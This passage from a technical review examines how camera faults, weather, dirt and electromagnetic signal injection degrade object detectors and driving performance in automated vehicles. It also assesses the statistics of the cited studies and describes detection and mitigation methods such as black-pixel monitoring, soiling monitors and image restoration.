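How much a detector's performance drops under a fault depends on both the fault and the network's training data, and most of these experiments can't separate the two. For example, FastBox was slightly more robust to altered brightness than the other single-camera detectors, and it was the only one of them trained with random changes of brightness and contrast. But it was also trained on 7,001 images, compared with 3,741 for the others, and it has a different architecture, so any of these three differences could explain the result. Ceccarelli and Secci consider their data insufficient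 to judge the benefit of training with these random changes.

None of the six had trained on pictures with altered colours, which may partly explain why they failed so badly on images without colour. The networks in the rain study were trained on COCO's everyday photographs, with no further training on BDD100K. They scored below 0.4 even in dry weather, so it is unclear whether a network trained for the road would respond to rain in the same way.

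Training a network on one kind of image damage doesn't guarantee that it will tolerate that damage. The network that drove the car in Ceccarelli and Secci's simulation had trained on pictures with missing pixels, blur, noise and altered colours. It coped well with a single dead pixel, but blur and noise were still among the five worst faults. The damage in training may have been milder than in the test.

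To isolate the effect of training with a simulated fault, a team would train the same network twice on the same pictures, once with the fault added and once without, and test both versions on pictures with the real fault. A gain shown only on simulated faults could mean that the network has learned to handle only the simulated version.

### From missed cars to collisions

Ceccarelli and Secci ran the driving test in the CARLA simulator. At each step, the network received the car's speed and one image of 384 by 160 pixels, and marked the path with five points on the image. A controller turned these points into steering, throttle and braking. The simulated town had 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians. The destination was straight ahead in 50 runs and one turn away in another 50, and a further 50 runs covered longer routes with several turns.

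They did these 150 runs once with clean pictures and once with each of 17 faults, for a total of 2,700 runs and about 80 hours of simulated driving. Each run ended at the first collision or when the car ran out of time.

There were 4 collisions with clean pictures, 5 with one dead pixel and 6 with banding. These counts are too small to show that either fault makes driving more dangerous. Even if banding had no effect, ten collisions would split 6 to 4 or more unevenly between two equal sets of runs about three times in four. The 4 collisions with clean pictures are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.7 to 7 per cent of runs. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 4 in 150 from one of 6 in 150 would take roughly 2,800 runs for each condition.

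All the runs used the same random seed, so vehicles and pedestrians started from the same positions. This makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove chance. A slight change in steering can bring the car to a junction a second later, when a different vehicle is crossing. Repeating the clean runs with several seeds would show how much the count varies without any fault.

The paper describes the driving network as robust to 200 dead pixels, but it also cites the number of collisions under this fault as evidence that faults with small visual effects alter the network's decisions. By the same calculation as before, up to 12 collisions would be compatible with chance, and 13 or more would suggest a real effect. The paper names only the single dead pixel and banding as close to the clean result, so the count for 200 pixels was probably higher than 6, but the fault wasn't among the five worst.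 The 2020 paper made a similar claim about 50 dead pixels. Without a significance test, it is too definite to call the network either robust to the fault or affected by it.

The five worst faults were a black picture, blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens. The broken lens is the odd one, because most detectors in the KITTI test tolerated it well. Conversely, missing colour brought most detectors close to zero but was not among the worst faults for driving. Several differences between the tests could explain this:

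- The driving picture is much smaller. A blur of 12 pixels is 3 per cent of its width, while 10 pixels are only 0.8 per cent of a KITTI picture's.
- The 2020 software mixed some overlays into the picture with a function that gives the overlay the same weight everywhere. A "scratch" added in this way can also lower the contrast of the whole scene.
- The network had trained on altered colours, and the KITTI detectors hadn't.
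- The network has to find a path, not just other cars.

The last difference matters most for interpreting AP. Most collisions happened in turns, while the car could generally avoid a vehicle directly ahead. The picture was often clear enough to show an obstacle in front but not to work out the route round a corner. AP for car detection would have missed this problem because it doesn't measure whether the software can find the road.

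Collision counts also miss some effects of camera faults. Some runs on straight roads succeeded even with a completely black picture, because the car rolled forward and nothing was in the way. In a few other runs, the car stopped for a vehicle and never moved again, which is safe in this town but may not be on a motorway. These runs count as timeouts, not collisions, so the faults rank differently by collisions than by successful runs.

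To link the two kinds of score, a tester could record which objects the detector missed, for how many frames, and what the car then did, all in the same simulated runs. This requires a driving system with a separate detector, unlike the one in this test, which computes a path directly from the camera image.

### Two causes at once

The 2020 paper reports the driving results separately for three kinds of weather, which shows how much a fault's effect can depend on the weather. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision. Each column covers 48 or 51 runs per fault. "At most" marks faults outside the five worst in that weather.

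| Fault | Clear noon | Wet, cloudy noon | Heavy rain at sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| White picture | 98 | 96 | 96 |
| Black picture | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Blur | 47 | 63 | 60 |
| Brightness raised 2.5 times | 69 | at most 33 | at most 27 |
| Strong noise | 33 | 33 | 35 |
| Condensation | at most 33 | 35 | 27 |

The difference for raised brightness is too large to be chance. A likely reason is that bright parts of a sunny scene reach the maximum pixel value. Multiplying a pixel of 120 by 2.5 gives 300, but the image can't store values above 255, so everything brighter becomes the same white. A pixel of 80 in a duller scene becomes 200 and stays distinct from its neighbours. The apparent effect of weather on blur could be chance, given so few runs.

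In another example, Li and colleagues found that the combined loss from obstruction and windscreen distortion was not the sum of the separate losses. They call the two causes independent, but this means only that dirt and a distorting windscreen occur independently of each other, and their effects on a detector may still interact.

When two camera faults occur together, a detector may miss fewer or more objects than the sum of its misses under each fault alone. Suppose a detector finds 100 cars in clean images, but misses 10 of them when the view is obstructed and 5 when the image is distorted. With both faults, it may miss only 10 cars, rather than 15, if the 5 missed under distortion are among the 10 missed under obstruction. But it may also miss 30, because it could recognise a half-hidden car by its outline and a distorted one by its wheels, and neither cue is available if the wheels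 are hidden and the outline is bent.

When losses are large, adding them can't predict the effect of combined faults, because the sum can exceed the detector's original score. Three faults that each lowered SqueezeDet+'s AP of 89 by 32 points would give a predicted AP below zero. Flare lowered it by 32 points and the worst raindrop overlay by 48, so addition predicts an AP of 9 for the two together. If each fault instead removed a fixed share of the remaining AP, the detector would keep 57/89 of its score after flare and 41/89 of that after raindrops, for an AP of 26. Both formulas are guesses until someone tests the combination, and the 17-point gap between them is larger than the entire loss from the worst dirt overlay.

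### Faults that last a few frames

The driving test applied each fault to every frame of a run. This represents a lasting fault, such as a scratched lens, but not a transient one, such as a brief loss of contrast or a burst of bad frames. A car might cope with half a second of blur on a straight road but collide if the blur came during a turn.

The fault-injection toolkit from Possenti and colleagues can simulate such bursts in recorded data. A schedule sets which frames contain the fault, and researchers can reuse it with another detector. The software labels each frame with the fault's category and severity, and the part of the sensor affected.

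The labels let a tester score the burst separately. Suppose recall is 0.9 in fault-free frames and 0.3 during a fault that lasts 30 of 300 frames. The detector misses 70% of objects during the fault, which lasts one second at 30 frames per second or three seconds at 10. Yet recall over the whole recording only falls to 0.84.

Possenti and colleagues demonstrate the toolkit with example pictures from Boreas, a driving dataset with camera, LiDAR and radar recordings. The pictures show how the faults look but don't measure how much they reduce a detector's score. Testing the consequences of a wrong decision requires a simulator, because the car in a recording follows the same route whatever the detector reports. Possenti and colleagues mention CarFASE, an open-source tool for the CARLA simulator, whose developers demonstrated it on the driver-assistance system OpenPilot with brightness faults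 and scattered black and white pixels. A burst that sharply lowers recall in the recordings would be worth testing in simulation at several points along the route.

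## What electromagnetic interference does to detectors

Electromagnetic interference causes image damage ranging from false-colour stripes, which appear after image lines are lost, to semi-transparent rainbow bands. Researchers have measured how this damage affects detectors by disturbing real cameras on a bench and by adding stripes to pictures in software. The bench tests all used signal injection, which can damage a picture on demand.

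### Hidden, created and altered objects

Jiang and colleagues showed 100 road images from BDD100K on a monitor and filmed them with a Raspberry Pi camera and two dashboard cameras. The interference added one stripe of varying position and width to each picture, and four detectors processed the results. The interference succeeded in a trial if it made the detector miss at least one object, detect one that wasn't there or change an object's class. The table gives the percentage of trials with each outcome, averaged over the three cameras. One trial can count in several columns.

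| Detector | Any change | Object hidden | Object created | Object altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 82.7 | 69.4 | 41.4 | 16.5 |
| YOLOv4 | 85.7 | 69.4 | 50.9 | 23.4 |
| YOLOv5 | 93.4 | 78.5 | 67.4 | 28.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 98.5 | 91.5 | 80.4 | 42.4 |
| Mean | 90.1 | 77.2 | 60.0 | 27.8 |

The choice of camera made almost no difference, with averages between 89.7 and 90.6 per cent.

The effect may be less severe than these figures suggest, because the criterion is loose. A picture in which one distant parked car disappears counts the same as one in which every car does. If each picture contained ten objects, and each object had an independent 16 per cent chance of changing, about 82.5 per cent of pictures would show at least one change; with a 34 per cent chance, about 98 per cent would. A detector that returns many boxes also has more opportunities for a change, which may partly explain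 why Faster R-CNN had the worst result.

Jiang and colleagues compared each result with the detector's own output on the clean picture, not with human labels. If the detector had drawn a false box on the clean picture and the stripe removed it, the trial counted as a hidden object. A box with a confidence close to the threshold can also appear or disappear between two clean pictures because the sensor noise differs. The paper reports no comparison between clean pictures, so it is unknown how many of the changes would have happened without the interference.

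The success rate also has little room to rise. In a separate series with the Raspberry Pi, ten stripes raised it only from 93.1 to 97.3 per cent, although ten stripes damage a picture far more than one.

A stricter count gives lower figures. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, reused 85 pairs of clean and striped pictures from Jiang and colleagues' dataset. At least three people labelled the objects, and the team discarded errors it judged unrelated to the interference. By this count, Faster R-CNN missed a real object or detected a nonexistent one in 76.7 per cent of the striped pictures, and in 41.2 per cent after further training on the clean ones. The two studies used different selections of pictures and probably different versions of the detector, so the stricter criterion explains only part of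 the difference.

### Real street scenes

A picture of a monitor is not quite a picture of a road, so Zhang and colleagues also photographed a real street from a bridge. They took 94 pairs, each with one clean and one striped picture in quick succession. With detectors trained only on COCO's everyday photographs, the mAP (in per cent, over several overlap thresholds) was:

| Detector | Street, clean | Street, striped | Monitor, clean | Monitor, striped |
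|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 16.0 | 10.9 | 25.4 | 16.0 |
| YOLOv8 | 26.9 | 21.0 | 28.5 | 26.8 |
| Co-DETR | 31.6 | 26.8 | 32.4 | 31.8 |

YOLOv8 and Co-DETR lost more performance on the street than on the monitor, while Faster R-CNN lost less. Testing on a monitor therefore doesn't seem to consistently overestimate or underestimate the loss on the street, although the scenes and stripes also differed between the two settings.

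The detectors' scores on clean pictures were low, which left little room for interference to reduce them. The team therefore trained each detector further on the clean pictures from each set. After this training, interference lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 67.6 to 50.5 per cent on one set and from 69.9 to 42.8 on the other. YOLOv8 lost more than half its score on both (68.0 to 31.1 and 81.9 to 37.3). Co-DETR started at about 90 on both sets and lost less than 2 points on either.

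Zhang and colleagues attribute these differences to how each detector works. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies them. The stripes disrupted the first step, so some objects, especially small pedestrians and cars, never reached the second. YOLOv8 locates and classifies objects in a single pass. It sometimes mistook a large striped area for a truck, and after the extra training it made this error 34 times in the street pictures. Co-DETR is a transformer, a type of network that relates each part of a picture to the others, and the team suggests that this design makes it more robust.

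The evidence that transformers withstand the stripes better is weak, however. The striped test pictures showed the same scenes as the clean training pictures, and the paper describes no separate test set, so Co-DETR may partly have memorised where the cars were. Results from another study by the same group suggest transformers have no such advantage. In *Modeling Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Camera-based Smart Systems*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) added between 1 and 20 simulated stripes to COCO pictures. DETR, an earlier transformer, and the two-stage Mask R-CNN each lost 51 per cent of their mAP50, while YOLOv8 lost 19 per cent.

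### Rainbow bands

Interference that changes pixel values before the sensor digitizes them leaves every line in place, and the damage is milder. In their 2025 study of rainbow artefacts, Zhang and colleagues compared six detectors on 93 street scenes, again filmed from a monitor:

| Detector | Recall, clean | Recall, disturbed | mAP50, clean | mAP50, disturbed | Share of mAP50 kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
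| YOLOv5, nano | 0.719 | 0.513 | 0.775 | 0.632 | 82 |
| YOLOv8, nano | 0.750 | 0.555 | 0.797 | 0.684 | 86 |
| YOLOv10, nano | 0.774 | 0.607 | 0.820 | 0.672 | 82 |
| YOLO11, nano | 0.709 | 0.550 | 0.774 | 0.647 | 84 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.832 | 0.793 | 95 |
| DETR | 0.745 | 0.702 | 0.724 | 0.657 | 91 |

Faster R-CNN was the least affected detector here, although it was the most easily disturbed in Jiang and colleagues' test. The tests differed in both the type of damage and the criterion, so a ranking from one kind of interference evidently can't be assumed to hold for another.

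Size may matter as much as design. Each of the four YOLO networks is the smallest in its family, whereas this Faster R-CNN uses a very large feature extractor. On COCO-C, Faster R-CNN kept a larger share of its score when it had a larger extractor. A fair test of the designs would need networks of similar size.

YOLOv8's precision rose from 0.736 to 0.810 while its recall fell by almost 20 points, so anyone measuring only precision would have seen an improvement.

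### Making stripes in software

Bench tests produce a few hundred pictures at best, because they need special equipment and a camera that saves raw data. Liao, Yan and colleagues, in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, therefore developed a simulator that works on finished colour pictures:

1. It selects the rows that a stripe will cover.
2. In rows where the Bayer pattern has red and green filters, it replaces the red value with the green value from the next row, and the green value with the next row's blue.
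3. In rows with green and blue filters, it replaces green with the next row's red, and blue with the next row's green.
4. It runs demosaicing on the result to produce a full-colour picture.

For a uniform patch, such as the dull green one in the earlier example, this gives the same purple as a lost line.

The simulator leaves out some of the real damage. It keeps everything below a stripe in place, whereas lost lines in a real camera move the rest of the picture up and can leave lines from an earlier frame at the bottom. It also swaps colours after white balance instead of before, so grey asphalt stays grey, whereas a lost line in a real camera can turn it magenta. Unless the simulator corrects for this elsewhere, its stripes will be too faint on road surfaces.

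Zhang and colleagues' 2024 simulator avoids these two problems by removing rows from raw data. But COCO contains only processed images, so they first had to estimate the raw values, a conversion that they say typically reduces performance by 5 to 20 per cent. If the clean images in their comparison were not converted in the same way, the conversion could account for all of YOLOv8's 19 per cent loss.

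Even with real raw data, the simulated pictures lacked the coloured dots that real interference added. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, two clean shots of the same scene scored 0.87 after processing, and a real and a simulated striped picture scored 0.80. The gap widened with more stripes. Jiang and colleagues, who built their own simulator, sometimes found that real and simulated stripes differed in colour because the camera had changed its exposure, and noted that detectors are sensitive to this.

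### A check that cannot show equivalence

To test their simulator, Liao and colleagues took 300 real striped pictures from the 2024 bench work, made from 100 COCO photographs at three levels of damage. They then simulated the same number of stripes, in the same positions, on the same photographs. They ran twelve detectors on both sets and compared the losses in mAP. Nine t-tests, one for each combination of damage level and mAP variant, gave p-values from 0.373 to 0.950. The team concluded that the simulated pictures "do not differ significantly" from the real ones.

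This is a correct reading of the tests, but it doesn't show that the simulation is accurate. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference. A high value can mean that the two sets agree, or that the data are too scattered to show a difference.

Detectors differ a lot in how much they lose, which can hide a difference between the two average losses. If the losses had a standard deviation of 8 points across the twelve detectors, an unpaired t-test would find a difference significant only above about 6.8 points, so a simulator that understated every detector's loss by 5 points would pass. A paired t-test, which compares the two losses for each detector, is much more sensitive. If those differences had a standard deviation of 2 points, an average difference of 1.3 points would be significant. The paper doesn't say which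 form of the test it used.

To show equivalence, the team would have to set a tolerable error beforehand, say 3 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. The check would also need road images, because a simulator that works on everyday photographs could still fail on large areas of grey asphalt.

### Striped driving pictures

The simulator let Liao and colleagues test far more pictures than any bench study could. They sorted 10,000 pictures from BDD100K by weather, scene and time of day, then randomly split each category into a clean group and groups with mild (1 to 6 stripes), moderate (7 to 12) and severe (13 to 20) damage. These ranges come from the bench pictures, so "severe" refers to damage seen in the laboratory, not to a condition known from the road.

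Three networks processed the pictures. Each detects vehicles and also marks the drivable area, the part of the road that the car may use. Results for one of them, A-YOLOM, were:

| Pictures | Score | Clean | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | Vehicles, mAP50 | 0.796 | 0.696 | 0.474 | 0.291 |
| Clear weather | Drivable area, mIoU | 0.914 | 0.892 | 0.843 | 0.791 |
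| Highway | Vehicles, mAP50 | 0.782 | 0.622 | 0.379 | 0.240 |
| City street | Vehicles, mAP50 | 0.812 | 0.739 | 0.530 | 0.348 |

In clear weather, the mean vehicle score over the three damage levels is 0.487, so the relative performance under corruption (rPC) is 0.487 / 0.796 = 0.61. The same calculation for the drivable area gives 0.92. Each damage level used different pictures, so a difference of a point or two could be due to chance, but these losses are far larger. The networks treat cars, buses, trucks and trains as a single class, and the test does not measure pedestrian detection.

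Some of the gap between the two tasks comes from how they are scored. In mAP50, a moderately displaced box can lower the score as much as a missing one, while the drivable-area score counts every correct pixel. Averaging over classes can also raise the drivable-area score. If the drivable area fills 20 per cent of a picture and the network misses a third of it, the overlap is 0.67 for that area but 80 / 86.7 = 0.92 for the background, which gives an average of 0.79. If the background counts as a class, the severe score of 0.791 could therefore reflect a serious loss of road.

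The tasks probably also differ in difficulty. The road lies in roughly the same part of most pictures, so a network can partly infer its position, but vehicles can be almost anywhere. A distant car may fit entirely inside one stripe, while the road usually extends above and below it. The simulator's stripes are also faint on grey surfaces, which would make the drivable area easier to detect.

The drivable-area errors can still be dangerous. Liao and colleagues show cases in which a network marks the oncoming lane as drivable or misses much of the free road ahead, though they don't count how often these errors occur.

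Across the three networks, vehicle detection lost an average of 21.7, 52.7 and 70.9 per cent of its clean score on highways at the three levels of damage, and 10.3, 35.8 and 59.3 per cent on city streets. The team suggests that cluttered city scenes make the networks attend to finer detail. Distance could also explain the difference, because highways allow longer views and more of the vehicles may be small in the picture. Scores for each size of vehicle would help separate the two explanations. The highway result is more worrying for driving, because a fast car needs to detect others from further away.

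The weather comparison is less convincing. Liao and colleagues report that vehicle detection degrades least in snow, but their averages show this only for moderate damage. That result depends on one HybridNets detection score, 0.575, which is the only one higher than A-YOLOM's. A misprint for 0.475 would explain this exception.

### Stripes in video

All of these results are for single images. Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *Out of Sight, Out of Track* that earlier work on electromagnetic damage had not explored its effect on tracking. They added simulated stripes to two sets of pedestrian videos and tested five trackers, which follow each person from frame to frame. Each disturbance lasted three frames, and software searched for the stripes that would disrupt tracking most.

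The main score, HOTA, combines how well a tracker finds people with how consistently it keeps their identities, on a scale from 0 to 100. It fell by 6 to 16 points across the five trackers. MOTR dropped the most, from 58.6 to 42.8. Its detection score fell only from 49.9 to 47.9, but its identity score fell from 70.4 to 39.4, so it still found most of the people but no longer identified them consistently. A frame-by-frame AP would not have reflected most of this damage. The other four trackers' detection and identity scores fell more evenly.

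The effect can outlast the stripes. In one example, the tracker MOTR had not recovered the original identities 15 frames after the disturbance, or half a second at 30 frames per second. Software that estimates a pedestrian's speed from earlier positions would have to restart its estimate.

These results are for the worst stripes the search found, and the paper's comparison for this kind of damage doesn't include randomly placed stripes. Accidental stripes would probably do less harm on average. The trackers also all belong to one family, which passes learned information from each frame to the next. More traditional trackers, which detect objects first and then link the boxes, may recover faster.

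### How far the bench results reach

In Jiang and colleagues' main tests, the source of interference was less than 10 centimetres from the camera, and a better antenna extended the range to just over 30. A camera on a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour would be within 30 centimetres of a roadside source for at most 43 milliseconds, little more than one frame. The results are therefore more relevant to a source that travels with the camera, such as faulty equipment mounted beside it. They don't show that a roadside source could disturb a passing car's camera for long enough to matter.

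Jiang and colleagues came closest of these studies to a road test, with a trial using a dashboard camera mounted in a vehicle. They show six example pictures, which include cars the detector missed, a person it reported who wasn't there and a car it classified as a boat. They give no success rate, and the camera's output did not control the vehicle. A driver-assistance system might ignore a false person that lasts one frame, or use radar to detect a car that the camera missed.

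None of these studies tested a driver-assistance camera from a production car, and Zhang and colleagues' 2026 work on detecting interference again used a Raspberry Pi. Manufacturers may have relevant results from their immunity tests, but the usual criteria cover the camera's function or picture, not a detector's output.

None of the studies measured a detector under unintended interference. The striped pictures that camera owners posted online don't show how many frames were normal. The studies also don't report how often stripes occur on the road, so we can't use their results to calculate a risk per hour of driving. If a car saved the frames in which packet checks failed, engineers could count them and run them through the detector.

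## Detecting a damaged image and limiting the harm

Nobody knows how often interference or dirt damages frames on the road, but engineers still have to plan for it. They can prevent the damage, detect it, repair the image, make the network more tolerant, or have the car stop relying on the camera. Repairing the image and switching away from the camera both depend on detecting the damage, but a more tolerant network can help even when the damage goes undetected.

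### Keeping the image clean

Jiang and colleagues consider shielding the image transmission lines the first and most effective measure against interference. Shielding does not help with glare, where exposure matters more. Kühr and colleagues used a test camera to show that high-dynamic-range imaging can reduce the effect of a blinding light. For example, the sensor from the noise model has pixels that fill up at 10,000 electrons, and its long exposure lasts 16 times as long as its short one. A light that would release 100,000 electrons in the long exposure releases only 6,250 in the short one, so the pixel can still measure it. A light three times as strong fills the pixel in both exposures and leaves a white patch.

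### Covered pixels as an alarm

Zhang and colleagues (2026) detect signal injection that gets past the shield by monitoring the sensor's optically black pixels, which are covered. Nothing in the scene can change the value of these pixels, so an unusual value points to a disturbance in the electronics.

The rule raises an alarm if the value K of a black pixel exceeds a threshold θ. Without interference, K consists only of noise. Let N(x) be the probability that noise alone gives a value of x or less. To keep false alarms rare, the engineer picks a small probability ε and sets θ = N⁻¹(1 − ε), so that noise exceeds θ with probability ε. The paper prints N⁻¹(ε) instead, which is probably a mistake, because it would put the threshold below almost all normal values and cause constant alarms.

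Interference that adds δ to the pixel escapes notice if the noise is no higher than θ − δ, which has the probability N(θ − δ). If it affects r rows and the rows are independent, the probability that it escapes in all of them is

N(θ − δ)^r

If interference had a 0.9 chance of going undetected in each row, it would go undetected 35 per cent of the time over 10 rows but only 0.5 per cent of the time over 50.

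Zhang and colleagues assume this independence, which is optimistic because supply noise, for example, can affect neighbouring rows in much the same way. If the 50 rows behaved like five blocks of ten identical rows, the chance of escaping would be 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent.

Checking many rows also increases the chance of a false alarm. One of the sensors has 1,944 rows, and the simplest version of the method flags a frame if any row exceeds the threshold. If each row had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm and the rows were independent, the method would flag 86 per cent of clean frames. Limiting false alarms to 2.7 per cent of frames would require a false-alarm probability of about 1 in 71,000 per row.

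Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a Raspberry Pi with four models of image sensor. Most manufacturers don't give users access to the black pixels, so the team covered ordinary pixels with opaque material and read their raw values. Interference raised the mean only from 15.9 to 23.8, but it raised the standard deviation from 1.5 to 40.4, because some pixels became extremely bright while others hardly changed. The standard deviation was therefore a better indicator of interference than the mean.

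The team reports two measures of accuracy. The ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen disturbed frame scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common. The abstract gives the best results as a ROC-AUC of 99.6 per cent and an EER of 0.027, but two of the sensors had a lower EER:

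| Sensor | Black-pixel columns | ROC-AUC | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| OV5647 | 16 | 0.996 | 0.027 |
| IMX219 | 16 | 0.980 | 0.042 |
| IMX708 | 4 | 0.992 | 0.009 |
| IMX378 | 4 | 0.991 | 0.012 |

The method is also fast, taking 0.135 milliseconds per frame on the Raspberry Pi. A neural network for the same task was nearly perfect but took 100 to 200 milliseconds, which is too slow to keep up with video at 30 frames per second, where a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds.

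### What a 2.7 per cent error rate means

The paper's error rates are per frame. At 30 frames per second, a false-alarm rate of 2.7 per cent means about 2,900 false alarms per hour, too many for a car to brake or warn its driver each time. If interference damaged one frame in 100,000, there would be roughly 2,700 false alarms for every damaged frame.

Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more disturbances. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining several frames, for example by majority vote. If the errors were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would leave about two false alarms per hour, and requiring four would leave one every 17 hours. But the car would then ignore a disturbance that spoils only one or two frames.

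They also calculate a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷ that interference would go undetected in 30 consecutive frames. This again assumes independence, now between frames, which is hard to defend because the same source acting on the same camera is likely to affect each frame similarly. A disturbance that goes undetected once will often go undetected again. False alarms may also cluster, for instance while the sensor is hot. The team varied the sensor's temperature from 14 to 50 °C and found little change in clean frames, but a camera behind a sunlit windscreen can get hotter than 50 °C.

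Black pixels can't reveal every kind of interference. When the receiver discards a damaged line, it discards that line's black pixels too. If the other lines are unaffected, their black pixels look normal even though the picture has a stripe of false colour. An unsteady power supply also disturbs the black pixels, so an alarm based on them doesn't identify the cause.

Zhang and colleagues report that a leading sensor manufacturer and a vendor, both unnamed, confirmed that the method is feasible in products. A manufacturer could build the check into the ISP or give carmakers access to the black-pixel values. Either approach would still need tests on a vehicle camera with its own housing and cable.

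### Lost lines and stale frames

The packet checks detect the faults that the black pixels miss, provided the receiver responds to them sensibly. Jiang and colleagues advise manufacturers to follow the MIPI Alliance's recommendations for handling transmission errors. By their account, lost lines cause false colour because the next line takes the lost line's place, so leaving that place empty could be a simple repair.

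If line 500 is lost but the receiver leaves its row empty, line 501 still goes into row 501. Every later row then matches the color filter pattern that the ISP uses, and the damage affects only one line.

The ISP can fill the gap with the average of lines 498 and 502, which have the same filters as the missing line. Lines 499 and 501 are closer, but their filters are arranged differently. In the earlier example of a dull green patch, with raw values of red 80, green 120 and blue 60, the average restores the correct values of 120 and 60. Copying an adjacent line would give 80 and 120 instead, creating a thin line of false colour.

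To do this, the receiver has to identify which line is missing. It can usually do so by counting failed packets as well as good ones, but a disturbance might destroy a packet so completely that the receiver doesn't detect it. Having the sensor number each line would solve that problem. The receiver should also clear its memory before each frame so that lines from an earlier frame don't fill the gaps.

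Interpolation can repair one or two damaged image lines, but a disturbance of 0.3 milliseconds can destroy ten. A pedestrian 100 metres away may be only 17 pixels tall, so interpolating across ten lines could replace most of the pedestrian with road. The software should instead mark the lines as unseen, so that later stages don't take the absence of a bounding box to mean that the road is empty.

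The next table gives one reasonable set of responses to link errors. When an error counts as persistent depends on the car and its speed.

| Signal | First response | If it persists |
|---|---|---|
| One line fails its checksum | Keep its place, fill the gap and log the error | Report a possible fault in the cable or connector |
| A block of lines fails | Mark the block as unseen | Treat the camera as unavailable |
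| A frame number repeats | Discard the repeated frame and predict object positions from earlier ones | Restart the camera and rely on other sensors |
| A frame number is missing | Predict positions across the gap | Restart the camera and rely on other sensors |
| A time stamp is too old | Process the frame with its true time, or discard it | Slow down or hand over to the driver |

Jiang and colleagues also tried to detect stripes in finished pictures by measuring the colour difference between two images. They used six groups of images, each with 30 normal and 30 disturbed frames. In one group, the difference averaged 1.12 for normal frames and reached 3.97 for disturbed ones. This check would be less reliable on a moving car, where a tunnel entrance or an overtaking red lorry can also change the colours abruptly. It is most useful when the software cannot read the error flags.

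### Blocked and dirty views

A muddy windscreen triggers none of these alarms, because the sensor and the link are working correctly. Soiling monitors detect the dirt because it stays in one place in the picture while the road moves past.

A simple monitor divides the picture into tiles and measures the fine detail in each over several seconds of driving. In a clean tile, the detail rises and falls as lane markings, trees and vehicles pass through it. Mud hides this detail, so the monitor flags a tile if its detail stays low while the detail in other tiles changes. A neural network trained on labelled pictures of dirty lenses can do a similar job from a single frame. It may also distinguish water from mud, which helps the car choose between wiping and washing.

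Some clean tiles also contain little detail, such as those showing a night sky or a snowy field. The movement-based method doesn't work in a parked car, so dirt that collects on the lens overnight may go unnoticed until the car has driven some distance.

The position of the dirt matters as much as its area. Four blocked tiles are about 4 per cent of a picture divided into 12 by 8 tiles. They can hide every vehicle in the car's own lane beyond about 50 metres if they are in the middle, near the horizon, but might cover only sky if they are in a corner. A monitor that reports only the blocked percentage would give the same reading in both cases.

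Averaging over several seconds works for detecting mud, which usually builds up gradually. It is too slow for low sun at a tunnel exit or a cloud of dust, either of which can wash out the picture within a second. Detecting these requires quicker measurements, such as the share of pixels at maximum brightness or a sudden drop in contrast across the frame.

### Monitoring the network

Damage to an image matters only if it changes the detector's output, so some monitors examine the network as well as the image. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety monitor as a component that checks whether the system violates a safety property and triggers a corrective action if it does. The paper divides monitors into internal ones, which are part of the network, and external ones, which examine the network's input, internal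 values or output. The soiling monitor is an external monitor of the input.

A monitor that checks only the detector's own confidence scores can miss errors. Ferreira and colleagues warn that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence. When the detector misses a pedestrian, it outputs no box, so there is no low score to flag.

Comparing the detector's outputs across successive frames can reveal some of these misses. If six of eight tracked vehicles vanish between one frame and the next, a fault is more likely than six simultaneous departures. This check fails when the picture freezes, because every box stays where it was, and when the detector has never found the object. In the second case, a monitor that compares the values in one of the network's layers with their normal range in training might detect the damage.

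Ferreira and colleagues argue that monitors should be tested on how well they detect wrong predictions. Researchers often test how well monitors recognise images that differ from the training data, but Ferreira and colleagues object that an unfamiliar image can be harmless and a familiar one can still cause an error. The rain study by Brophy and colleagues supports them, because its detectors scored almost the same on pictures labelled "rainy" as on dry ones. A monitor that flagged every rainy picture would therefore raise many needless alarms.

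A monitor that identifies damaged frames with 100 per cent accuracy can still miss more than half of the object detector's serious errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 frames are damaged, and the detector makes a serious error in 40 of these and in 45 of the 900 clean ones. The monitor would flag the 100 damaged frames, catching 40 of the 85 errors and missing the 45 in clean frames. The other 60 flags would be needless alarms.

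### Restoring the image

Image restoration is meant to remove the damage before the detector runs. It works best when the missing values can be predicted from undamaged neighbouring pixels, as with a dead pixel or a single lost line. For larger damage, a restoration network can be trained on pairs of damaged and clean images. Its output will look plausible, but it can't recover a cyclist whom the camera never recorded, and a smooth patch of restored road may hide the loss. Passing on a map of the restored areas would let later software treat them as less reliable.

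Ferreira and colleagues note that the choice of technique depends heavily on how much noise the data contain. A filter strong enough for a very noisy frame will blur small objects in a clean one, so the filter needs a reliable measurement of the noise. Restoration must also be fast, because the detector leaves only 7.5 milliseconds per frame for it under the limits that Chen and colleagues cite.

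The measured gains can be small. The repair module in *Repair Before You Fuse* added about 3 points to a camera-LiDAR detector's average score on corrupted data. The corruptions were simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how well the module would work with a dirty lens or a disturbed cable.

### Training and adapting the network

Developers can also corrupt a share of the training images while keeping the correct labels, so that the network learns to rely more on features that survive the damage. This method adds no delay at run time and does not need an alarm to flag damaged images.

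The benefit of training on corrupted pictures depends on how closely the corruptions resemble real ones. The repainted training pictures of Michaelis and colleagues, for example, helped much more on Cityscapes-C than on real pictures taken at night or in snow. Cityscapes-C also tested transfer, because repainting isn't one of its corruptions. The training set also needs clean pictures, because training on repainted ones alone sharply lowered the score on clean pictures.

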